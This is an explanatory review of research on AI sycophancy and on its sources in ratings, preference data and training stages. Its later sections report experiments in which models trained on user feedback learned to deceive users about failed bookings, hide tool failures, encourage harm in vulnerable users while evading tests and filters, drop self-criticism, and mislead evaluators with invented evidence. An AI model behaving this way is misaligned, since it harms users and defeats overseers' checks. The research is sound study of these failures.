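The two main studies' ratings are easier to reconcile than their outcomes. The supportive model in Cheng and colleagues' live chats endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do, and people preferred it to a disapproving one. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was also about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models they tested, and people slightly preferred it to a more sycophantic one. Both results make sense if people's ratings rise with agreement up to roughly the level of current products, then level off or fall.

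Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model. One version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, and one was told to be strongly sycophantic.

Participants rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, on five-point scales. Ratings of the two sycophantic versions didn't differ reliably from those of the ordinary one, though with about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed small differences.

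In a separate test, the extra sycophancy made the model much less accurate when a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version finished with 82% of its answers correct, compared with 60% for the ordinary version, 45% for the mildly sycophantic one and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. But the people who gave the ratings never saw those mistakes, because they were discussing matters of opinion. They may also have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner more than its disagreement, since its instructions could have changed both.

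Naveed and Fain ran a second experiment to see whether some versions helped people more than others. In it, 198 other people drafted two emails, got feedback from one of the four versions and revised their drafts. One email was a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones. People who worked with the accuracy-first version added the most words, about 15 on average compared with 9 for the ordinary version. But an AI grader rated the final emails similar in quality across all four groups. The task may have been too easy for honest criticism to make much difference. Because different people rated the chatbots and wrote the emails, the two experiments also can't show whether anyone preferred the feedback that helped them less.

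The clearest evidence that ratings peak at a moderate level comes from a study of friendliness. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal to intensely eager for a relationship. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. Participants found the moderately friendly versions the most likeable and engaging, and liked the more intense ones less. The experiment didn't vary how much the model agreed with people, so it supports a peak for agreement only by analogy.

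A student who asks about a flawed proof might have a similar preference, and rate "Good idea, but this step assumes your conclusion" above both a bare correction and a claim that the proof is brilliant. In that case, the best-liked reply would also be helpful. But the student might instead prefer a warm reply that never mentions the circular step. A peak in ratings limits how far they encourage sycophancy, but the peak may come well after agreement stops helping. If it is near the level of sycophancy in the models that Cheng and colleagues tested, a chatbot could still be rated highly while excusing people whom almost everyone else would blame.

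### Visible flattery and one-sided advice

Obvious flattery may be what limits the appeal of a very sycophantic chatbot. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked people to read conversations between a chatbot and another person and describe the chatbot's behaviour. The answers separated into three traits, which the researchers called uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement.

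In two samples of about 290 people each, readers who saw more obsequiousness trusted the chatbot less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) and were less interested in using it. Excitement correlated with more trust (0.24 and 0.25), while uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with trust in either sample. These correlations don't prove that flattery reduced trust, because readers who already distrusted a chatbot might have been quicker to call its friendliness flattery.

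People may therefore fail to penalize agreement as they do flattery. This matters because one-sided content seems to influence people more than compliments do. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of how much a chat changed the gap between opposing participants, and flattery was the weakest. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested one-sided facts and validation separately in experiments on political conversations. One-sided facts made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. Participants regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

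If raters notice and dislike only the gushing tone, a company could improve its ratings by removing that tone while leaving the selective arguments in place.

Rathje and colleagues found that people enjoy validation, while Rehani and colleagues found that obsequiousness goes with distrust. The findings may differ because Rathje and colleagues' participants received the validation themselves, whereas Rehani and colleagues' participants read praise meant for someone else. People may be better at spotting flattery when they aren't its target. If so, that would be a further reason to expect annotators to be harder to flatter than users, though they may be no better at noticing what a reply left out.

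### Ratings after the first conversation

A rating at the end of one conversation can't show whether a chatbot's appeal will last. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, participants at first found the friendly versions of a chatbot about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to about 4 points, as the friendly versions became less engaging and the cold ones more so. Participants never rated the friendly versions as reliably more helpful, so helpfulness ratings gave a steadier comparison than engagement ratings.

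Although the friendly versions lost some of their appeal over the four weeks, people grew more attached to them in one respect, becoming sadder about ending the conversations. This sadness increased faster than it did among people who talked to the cold versions. Yet a month of conversations brought no detectable improvement in psychological or social health. A company that counted returning users might therefore overestimate how much the friendly versions helped people.

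Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Most discussed personal problems in twelve sessions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group had no chatbot. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Participants consistently rated the sycophantic chatbot more helpful and felt increasingly understood by it.

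However, people who used the agreeable chatbot became less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one, rating their real-world interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70. This is a small difference on a secondary measure, and they didn't spend less time with other people. The researchers suggest that friends and family seemed less understanding compared with a chatbot that always took the user's side.

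Even a hindsight rating might miss that kind of harm, because people may not connect their disappointment with a friend to a chatbot conversation the week before. Hindsight ratings could work better for advice with a visible result. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the chatbot and reported how willing they were to make amends before they had dealt with the other person again. Someone who felt vindicated by the chat might have rated it differently after the next argument with that person.

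## Audits of preference data and training stages

In the experiments on agreeable chatbots, researchers controlled how much each version would agree. Companies train models on messier data, in which two answers to the same prompt may differ in accuracy, length and tone as well as agreeableness. A 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of sycophancy in such data and did much to establish the now standard explanation that AI assistants flatter people because raters reward flattery. Two studies from late 2026 challenge that explanation. One checked whether the agreement raters preferred was warranted, and the other measured sycophancy before models learn from preferences.

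### How ratings became the standard explanation

Sharma and colleagues drew 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model used those features to predict which answer the crowdworker had preferred. It was correct for 71.3% of the pairs it hadn't seen, roughly the same accuracy as a large reward model trained on the same data.

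Other things being equal, crowdworkers were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs and biases, and they were also more likely to prefer a truthful one. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the strongest predictors of preference, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time, which may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

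Using this reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers used it to pick the best of several answers from an earlier Claude model, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested or to repeat the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to adjust its feedback to what the user liked.

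Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed too. But if the reward model had strongly discouraged sycophancy, they argued, reinforcement learning should have removed it, and it didn't. They concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause. All five assistants in the study had learned from human feedback, so there was no assistant trained without it for comparison.

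Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that researchers have widely repeated the explanation without testing it against earlier stages of training.

### Whether the user was right

Sharma and colleagues' features didn't separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to separate the two in October 2026. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept the conversations in which the user made at least one claim. The datasets were HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries choose among four answers.

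An AI grader first labelled each claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of four other categories, then rated the answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. Together, the two judgements show whether an answer failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. If a student says a circular proof is sound and asks for help with its layout, an assistant that fixes the layout without mentioning the circularity has agreed inappropriately, even if it doesn't praise the proof. Sympathy or encouragement doesn't count as agreement unless it endorses the claim.

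The first margin in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The second margin is calculated the same way, using only unwarranted agreement.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin (points) | Margin for unwarranted agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
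| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. For valid factual claims, the margin was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Preferred answers were also 0.7 to 4.1 points less likely to dispute something the user had got right. Some of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore a reasonable dislike of being contradicted without good reason.

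Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. That seems right, but the margins of about 2 points make the remaining problem look smaller than it is. In more than 80% of pairs, either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did, so the rater could not reward or punish inappropriate agreement by choosing between them. When only one answer agreed inappropriately, their figures imply that raters preferred that answer about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

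If two answers differed only in inappropriate agreement, a 58% preference for the agreeing answer would give it a reward lead of about 0.3. In Shapira and colleagues' model, a lead of that size could raise sycophancy from 30% of answers to about 60% under strong optimisation pressure (β = 4). Answers in real pairs also differ in other ways, so agreement may not account for all of the 58% preference.

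Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained mostly on conversations in which the user is right may learn to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong. Their audit can't show whether this happens, because they didn't train any models on the preference data.

The results also depend on the grader. It matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test answers, and whenever they differed, the grader had flagged inappropriate agreement and the majority hadn't. On the preference data itself, AI graders agreed with each other much less. The researchers tried three, and any two gave the same verdict on inappropriate agreement for 71% to 78% of answers. Any two agreed on which answer in a pair was more agreeable, or that the answers were tied, only 54% to 61% of the time.

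The overall margin was still positive in every dataset with all three graders. Random grading errors are unlikely to have created this preference, since they would tend to hide a real one. The researchers didn't repeat this check for narrower groups of claims, whose margins are less certain.

### Who rates, and under what conditions

For invalid claims about morality or other people, the audit found that the preferred answer was more agreeable by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but less agreeable by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

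Raters had different tasks in the three datasets. Chatbot Arena visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only imagined having written the request. Community Alignment recruited its annotators specifically for a study of how values differ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that an Arena visitor may vote for the answer they personally like, whereas a Community Alignment annotator may consider the values at stake more deliberately.

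This would fit Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. But the overall margin was slightly larger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena, so rating one's own conversation can't be the whole explanation. Chatbot Arena's users also sounded closed to disagreement more often.

Within datasets, too, raters generally favoured agreement more when the user sounded defensive or seemed to regard the matter as settled. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, the preferred answer was 3.5 points less agreeable. A student who asks for the mistake in a proof may therefore upvote a correction that a student who insists the proof is right would downvote.

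Community Alignment's better result has limits. Among its American annotators, the preferred answers to invalid factual claims were 10.1 points *more* agreeable, though this is based on only 375 comparisons. Three of the audit's authors also helped to create the dataset. Still, the differences are large enough that developers shouldn't treat people's preference for unwarranted agreement as fixed, since it depends partly on who the annotators are and what they are asked to do.

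How raters feel might also affect which answers they prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who label distressing material for long hours with little support may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Raters often work for the same contractor, on similar schedules and with similar material, so their preferences could shift together.

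Quality checks based on agreement between raters can catch one careless person who keeps disagreeing with everyone else, but they would miss a whole team that has drifted in the same direction, because its members still agree with each other. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't help either. Suppose strained raters produce a fifth of the labels and choose the more comforting answer 15 percentage points more often than they otherwise would. A comforting answer that would have won half its comparisons then wins 53%, however many labels the company buys.

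The shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the judgements of raters in the same group have a correlation of 0.1. Their labels provide only as much information as those of about 48 independent raters.

These numbers are all illustrative because the proposal includes no data from raters. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and nobody has shown that it applies to people who compare chatbot answers. A company with records of what each rater saw could test the idea by checking whether raters favor validating answers more as they see more distressing prompts. Even if they do, the effect may be limited to emotional conversations, and it wouldn't readily explain why a model approves a bad proof.

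### Sycophancy before preference training

Preference data can show what training rewards, but not how sycophantic a model was before that training. To find that out, Yang and colleagues used three models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have released copies from successive stages of training. All three learned first from example answers and then directly from preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also went through a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which a program can assign by, for example, comparing a maths answer with the known solution.

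The researchers gave each copy three tests. In their version of SycEval, the model answers a maths or medical question, and a user then argues for a wrong answer. The score is how often the model changes a correct answer to an incorrect one. In an opinion test that Ethan Perez and colleagues published in 2022, users describe themselves and their views, then ask the model to choose between two positions. A model that ignored those views would agree with the user about half the time. The third test, ELEPHANT, measures whether the model validates people who ask for advice, avoids direct guidance and accepts their account of the situation.

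The table gives the sycophancy score, in per cent, after each stage. SmolLM3's final version was made by merging two earlier copies and had no training with checkable rewards.

| Test | Model | Pretrained | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
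| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the model's score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. The large increases on ELEPHANT came when the models learned from example answers, which suggests that they learned an assistant's validating manner by imitation.

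The 92% figure slightly understates the effect of preference training, because it counts every point on the opinion test as sycophancy even though a score of 50% is neutral. Measured from 50%, Tülu 3 still had about 83% of its later sycophancy before preference training.

Some changes were also larger than the averages. On ELEPHANT's Reddit disputes, in which readers had blamed the writer, the share of OLMo 3's replies that emotionally validated the writer rose from 74% to 88% after preference training, while SmolLM3's share fell from 61% to 52%. Preference training can evidently change sycophancy considerably in either direction.

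The largest increase after training on example answers came during training with checkable rewards, which doesn't use preference data. OLMo 3's opinion score rose by 11.7 points at this stage, and its score on political questions went from 75% to 93%. Tülu 3's opinion score rose by only 1.5 points at the same stage. Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they couldn't examine the answers OLMo 3 had been rewarded for, because the developers released only the prompts and rewards. OLMo 3's increase is a reason not to assume that a model will stop echoing users once people's approval is no longer the reward.

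### Looking for sycophancy in the training examples

Yang and colleagues also tried to find out which training examples were responsible for sycophancy. They compared a model's internal activity when its answers agreed with the user and when they disagreed, and treated the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". Pushing SmolLM3's activity along this direction raised its sycophancy score from 23 to 49.5 out of 100, as judged by another model on 20 prompts. A comparable push at the layer they selected barely affected OLMo 3.

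They then measured how far each training example lay along this direction. Example answers and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models' training included 7 to 43 times as many example answers. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model also consisted of example answers.

This evidence is weaker than the test scores. One of the highest-scoring datasets for OLMo 3 contains maths problems, such as one about a farmer called Mr. Johnson who weighs his cows to check a news report. The typical answer explains how to compare this year's average weight with last year's and contains no flattery. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring examples often contain named people and cheerful words, so the measure may reflect style or subject matter as well as sycophancy.

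Counting examples is also a poor way to compare the two stages, because example answers teach a model what to write, while preference training teaches it from the contrast between two answers. In all three models' preference data, the preferred answers lay further along the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones. The data therefore favoured whatever this direction measures, even though the models' test scores often didn't rise.

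### Ratings at one remove

These results show that three models became sycophantic mostly before preference training, but not what the same preference data would have done to a model that started out less sycophantic. SmolLM3 already sided with the user on 92% of the opinion questions, so its score had little room to rise. The models also have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading assistants. Perez and colleagues found that larger models echoed users' opinions more often, so it is risky to generalise from small ones.

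The nine comparisons are also not fully independent, because each model appears in three of them and SmolLM3's preference data drew on the collection built for Tülu 3. Different preference data might have produced a different count of rises and falls.

Another difficulty is that the preferences may not have come from people. Yang and colleagues describe preference training in general as using human-annotated pairs, but some of the dataset names suggest that AI systems supplied the labels. One of OLMo 3's four preference datasets is called "llm_judged". Part of SmolLM3's data has a name that includes both a large and a very small version of the Qwen3 model, which suggests that SmolLM3's developers may have counted the larger model's answer as better. To the extent that the labels came from AI systems or such shortcuts, the study tests preference training as these developers practised it and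 is weaker evidence about human raters.

Human ratings may also have influenced the example answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced models wrote a large share of them, and that those models had already gone through preference training. If raters had taught one of those models to open with praise, a smaller model could learn the habit by imitating its answers and be sycophantic before its own preference training began. In the stage-by-stage comparison, the sycophancy would then seem to come from the example answers, even though it began with ratings.

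Yang and colleagues scored 1,000 pairs of human-written Reddit replies along the sycophancy direction. The replies scored lower than the models' training examples, and the reply that readers preferred scored higher than the other in only about 52% of pairs. This suggests that people have at most a slight preference for a sycophantic style. But Reddit readers may be harder to flatter because they were voting on replies to somebody else.

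None of the three models was trained on thumbs-up ratings from its own users. Chatbot Arena votes on moral claims suggest that people rating their own conversations may reward agreement much more strongly than annotators do. The study is good evidence against treating preference training as the usual source of sycophancy, but it does not show how much sycophancy training on live ratings would add.

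Yang and colleagues argue that developers should start earlier, by choosing and editing the text and example answers that models learn from. That advice holds even if ratings shaped the models that wrote those answers, because the smaller model learns from the answers either way. Developers could test whether ratings make a model sycophantic indirectly, through its example answers, by training two copies of the model. One copy would learn from answers written by people, and the other from a preference-trained assistant's answers to the same prompts. Developers would then compare the copies' sycophancy before training either on preference data.

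## Experiments that train models on ratings

Audits of existing models can only estimate what ratings contributed, because developers did not choose the data and training steps to isolate that effect. A more direct method is to reward a model for satisfying people and compare its behaviour before and after. In experiments of this kind, models developed behaviour roughly like the leniency, ingratiation and hiding of failures seen in rated workers. But most of the experiments used simulated raters and small models, so they are a poor guide to how common such behaviour is in commercial assistants.

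### Four ways to earn a good rating

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. They started mainly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated how satisfied those users would be. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, much as a company might use thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and they repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

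| Task | What pleased the simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to someone tempted by a harmful habit | Support for giving in | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Making a booking with a tool that fails out of the user's sight | Hearing that all was well | Claim the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advising someone unsure about doing something harmful | Enjoying it after going ahead | Leave out the risks |
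| Discussing politics | Agreement | Endorse the user's views, however extreme |

Before training, the chatbot did almost none of this, though it gave some bad advice in the third task. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a transplant patient was thinking of skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine. The trained chatbot said that missing one dose surely wouldn't matter much. The patient skipped it and came back delighted, long before any harm could have shown.

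When the chatbot approved plans that deserved a warning, it acted much like a lenient grader. The booking task resembles Lang and colleagues' example of an assistant that hides an error message from the user. In the booking task, the error message included an instruction not to give false information, but the trained chatbot still announced a successful booking.

These results depend heavily on the simulated users. The researchers set them up to reward harmful replies, and in the first experiments all of them did. Most real people who are trying to stay off drugs would probably not approve of a chatbot that encouraged a relapse. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority who would approve is enough to cause trouble.

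### Learning whom to flatter

To test this, the researchers repeated the first task with only 2% of users easily influenced. The chatbot could see notes on each user's character from earlier conversations. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the easily influenced users while giving the others sensible advice.

For example, the researchers gave one trained chatbot the same message twice, with different notes about the man who sent it. He had shouted at his staff and his wife and wanted to control his anger. When the notes described him as independent, the chatbot suggested exploring the causes of his stress. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

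Behaviour this selective is hard to find by sampling. Suppose the chatbot gives harmful advice to 90% of the vulnerable 2%, or 1.8% of all users. Someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a 40% chance of seeing no harmful advice. Standard tests may be even less likely to detect the behaviour, because their prompts usually lack the cues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues ran two published sycophancy tests and one toxicity test on their models. Scores often stayed the same even after training in which every user rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% of users did, the trained models scored no differently from the original.

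The researchers also gave the chatbot a private space to reason before replying. Some of this reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but most of it justified whatever training had rewarded. This would be expected if training selected the behavior first and the justifications developed afterward, though a model's written reasoning is an unreliable record of how it produced an answer.

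Targeting of this kind is mainly a danger when the ratings come from users. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so training can favour only tricks that work on annotators in general. But an assistant with a memory of past conversations may have a lot of information about the user who rates it.

### Safeguards that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep the benefits of user ratings without the harm. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the first task fell only slightly. But the safety examples improved the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safeguard had worked.

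The second used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried four versions of the filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the political and harmful-habit tasks, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, yet the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that got through. In the other two tasks, the filter often failed to recognise bad conversations. It stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned a subtler way to avoid admitting failure. One user wanted a pass for a film festival and was a little worried about reading subtitles. When the ticket tool failed, the chatbot didn't mention it, but agreed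 that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a short film before buying a pass.

A user would eventually discover a false booking, but might never suspect that the advice about subtitles hid a technical fault. After the filter removed the obvious deception, training could still reward a kind that was harder to detect.

### Repeats on other models

In 2026 two groups adapted these experiments to other models. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, 2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on three of the tasks, leaving out bookings. Half the simulated users were easily influenced, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others.

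Larger models were safer in the harmful-habit task, where the chatbot played a life coach and notes described the user's character (a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm). They were more harmful in the advice task (0.81) and the political one (0.72), where the model had to infer from the message who wanted validation. Further tests traced the reversal to features such as the chatbot's role and how openly the prompt identified easily influenced users, so size alone does not determine whether the problem grows or fades.

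Models could also sometimes earn good ratings without giving bad advice. A reply could satisfy the simulated users through its tone or its attention to their circumstances, and in the harmful-habit task the larger models earned high ratings while encouraging the habit much less. This resembles the telemedicine doctors who kept excellent ratings while prescribing few antibiotics.

The training method probably also matters. Williams and colleagues collected 160 conversations per round and trained on the ten best and ten worst, so one unusual but well-rated reply could influence the model a lot. Eshuijs and colleagues compared ten replies per step, five to each of two prompts. If a model encourages the harmful plan in 1% of its replies, the chance of seeing at least one such reply is about 80% in a round of 160 conversations and about 10% in a step of ten replies. Eshuijs and colleagues argue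 that training on a model's own typical replies therefore preserves some of its original caution.

Most safety tests given before training did not predict which models would turn harmful. The exception was a sycophancy test, on which models that scored as less sycophantic later exploited vulnerable users less in the advice task. Such a test may therefore help a developer choose which model to train, even if it misses targeted flattery after training.

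These 11 models were mostly from 2023 and 2024. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) trained a newer and larger one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. Simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true, such as that new streetlights were watching them. The reward favoured agreeing with users who trusted AI and giving reasonable answers to sceptical ones. Each trained version they evaluated agreed with the delusion in at least a fifth of its replies to trusting users, and its written reasoning rarely explained why it treated the two groups differently.

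In another of their tasks, the model had to build a chain of linked words and list every possible objection to its own answer. An AI grader read both the answer and the objections, so admitting a weakness could lower the score. Models trained on this reward often stopped criticising their answers, which is a simple case of concealing poor work. The researchers deliberately built a reward for bad behaviour into both tasks. The results show that a newer model will learn from such a reward, but they don't show that real users would give one.

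Biddulph and Carroll also tried having a second AI system rewrite the model's written instructions to raise the reward, instead of changing the model itself. The new instructions usually described the bad strategy openly. Deleting those passages, which isn't possible with ordinary training, reduced the bad behaviour.

### Convincing human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which real people judged the results. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of arguments about such questions. They rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly ran a few simple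 tests of their own.

After the model was trained, 35 people recruited online had three minutes to decide whether each of its answers about a story was right, with the story in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups approved more of the answers the model gave after training, but those answers were hardly any more likely to be correct.

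| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, reward specific to the task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators spent at least as much time checking answers after training as before, using the full three minutes on stories and slightly longer on programs. But the trained story model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read and still passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% and had a mistake that was easy to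 find.

Serious problems with the training weaken the evidence from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ratings teach models to conceal poor work. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and repeated part of the experiment for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on ICLR Blogposts. In the task of answering questions about stories, the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them off so early that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The model answering the questions usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it because it didn't see the story, so training could reward little except a persuasive argument.

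When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, Llama 3.1, training on the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving both models the information they needed.

Wen and colleagues said they limited the reward model's information intentionally, because real evaluators don't have time to check everything either. That limitation is reasonable to study, but a reward model that can't see the relevant passage of a story is a different problem from a hurried evaluator. They had also presented their set-up as ordinary RLHF, in which a developer would normally try to fix both faults.

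The ICLR Blogposts article doesn't settle how human evaluators would respond to the corrected model, because it didn't repeat the human evaluation. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be more convincing when it is wrong. The article also doesn't include a retrained programming model, though it reports that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems. Still, the corrected run makes it much less likely that ordinary preference data taught the story model to mislead rather than answer correctly. Carroll, who co-led the experiments with simulated users, still considers training on user feedback a real danger.

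Training an assistant to check a student's circular proof could resemble either version of the experiment. If the assistant can find the circular step and the reward model can recognise a correct diagnosis, training may well improve the diagnosis. If neither can follow the mathematics, training is more likely to make the assistant better at confidently explaining why the proof works.

### Claims that ignore the evidence

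In Wen and colleagues' story task, the model often couldn't have known the answer. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested models that had the relevant information. They used two small Llama models in a simulated shop, where a customer asks for a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The customer sees only the prices, while the assistant sees a product table showing the feature as present, absent or unknown.

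The assistant had been trained with RLHF for immediate customer satisfaction. The next table gives the share of replies in which Llama-3-8b, one of the models, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the product table showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not known | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80% of replies received the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. When customers heard that the cheapest product had everything they wanted, they had no reason to be disappointed yet. Ratings collected after the product arrived would presumably have been less favourable.

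The training might have made the model misread the product table, so Liang and colleagues also estimated its internal confidence. They asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave to each option. Their "bullshit index" compares this confidence with what the model told the customer:

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's confidence that a statement is true and whether it asserts the statement. If the model asserts only what it is confident about, r is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. A consistent liar would also score near 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs, but in reverse. An index near 1 means that what the model asserts is almost unrelated to its confidence.

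RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. The model's confidence still reflected the facts reasonably well, but its claims depended on them much less. Liang and colleagues describe the trained model as "uncommitted to reporting" the truth. The measure assumes that answers to multiple-choice questions reveal what information the model uses in conversation. Even without that assumption, the table shows that the assistant increasingly gave customers good news that contradicted the information it had.

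This behavior conceals a product's faults more than it flatters the customer. After RLHF, besides making outright false claims, the assistant did more "paltering", which means using true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Each instance of paltering also harmed customers' choices more, with the estimated loss nearly doubling.

The effect was much smaller outside the shop. On a broader set of 2,400 situations, the four kinds of misleading language the researchers counted became about 8% to 10% more frequent, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop. The shop was designed to make honesty conflict with satisfaction, and most conversations with an assistant involve less of that conflict.

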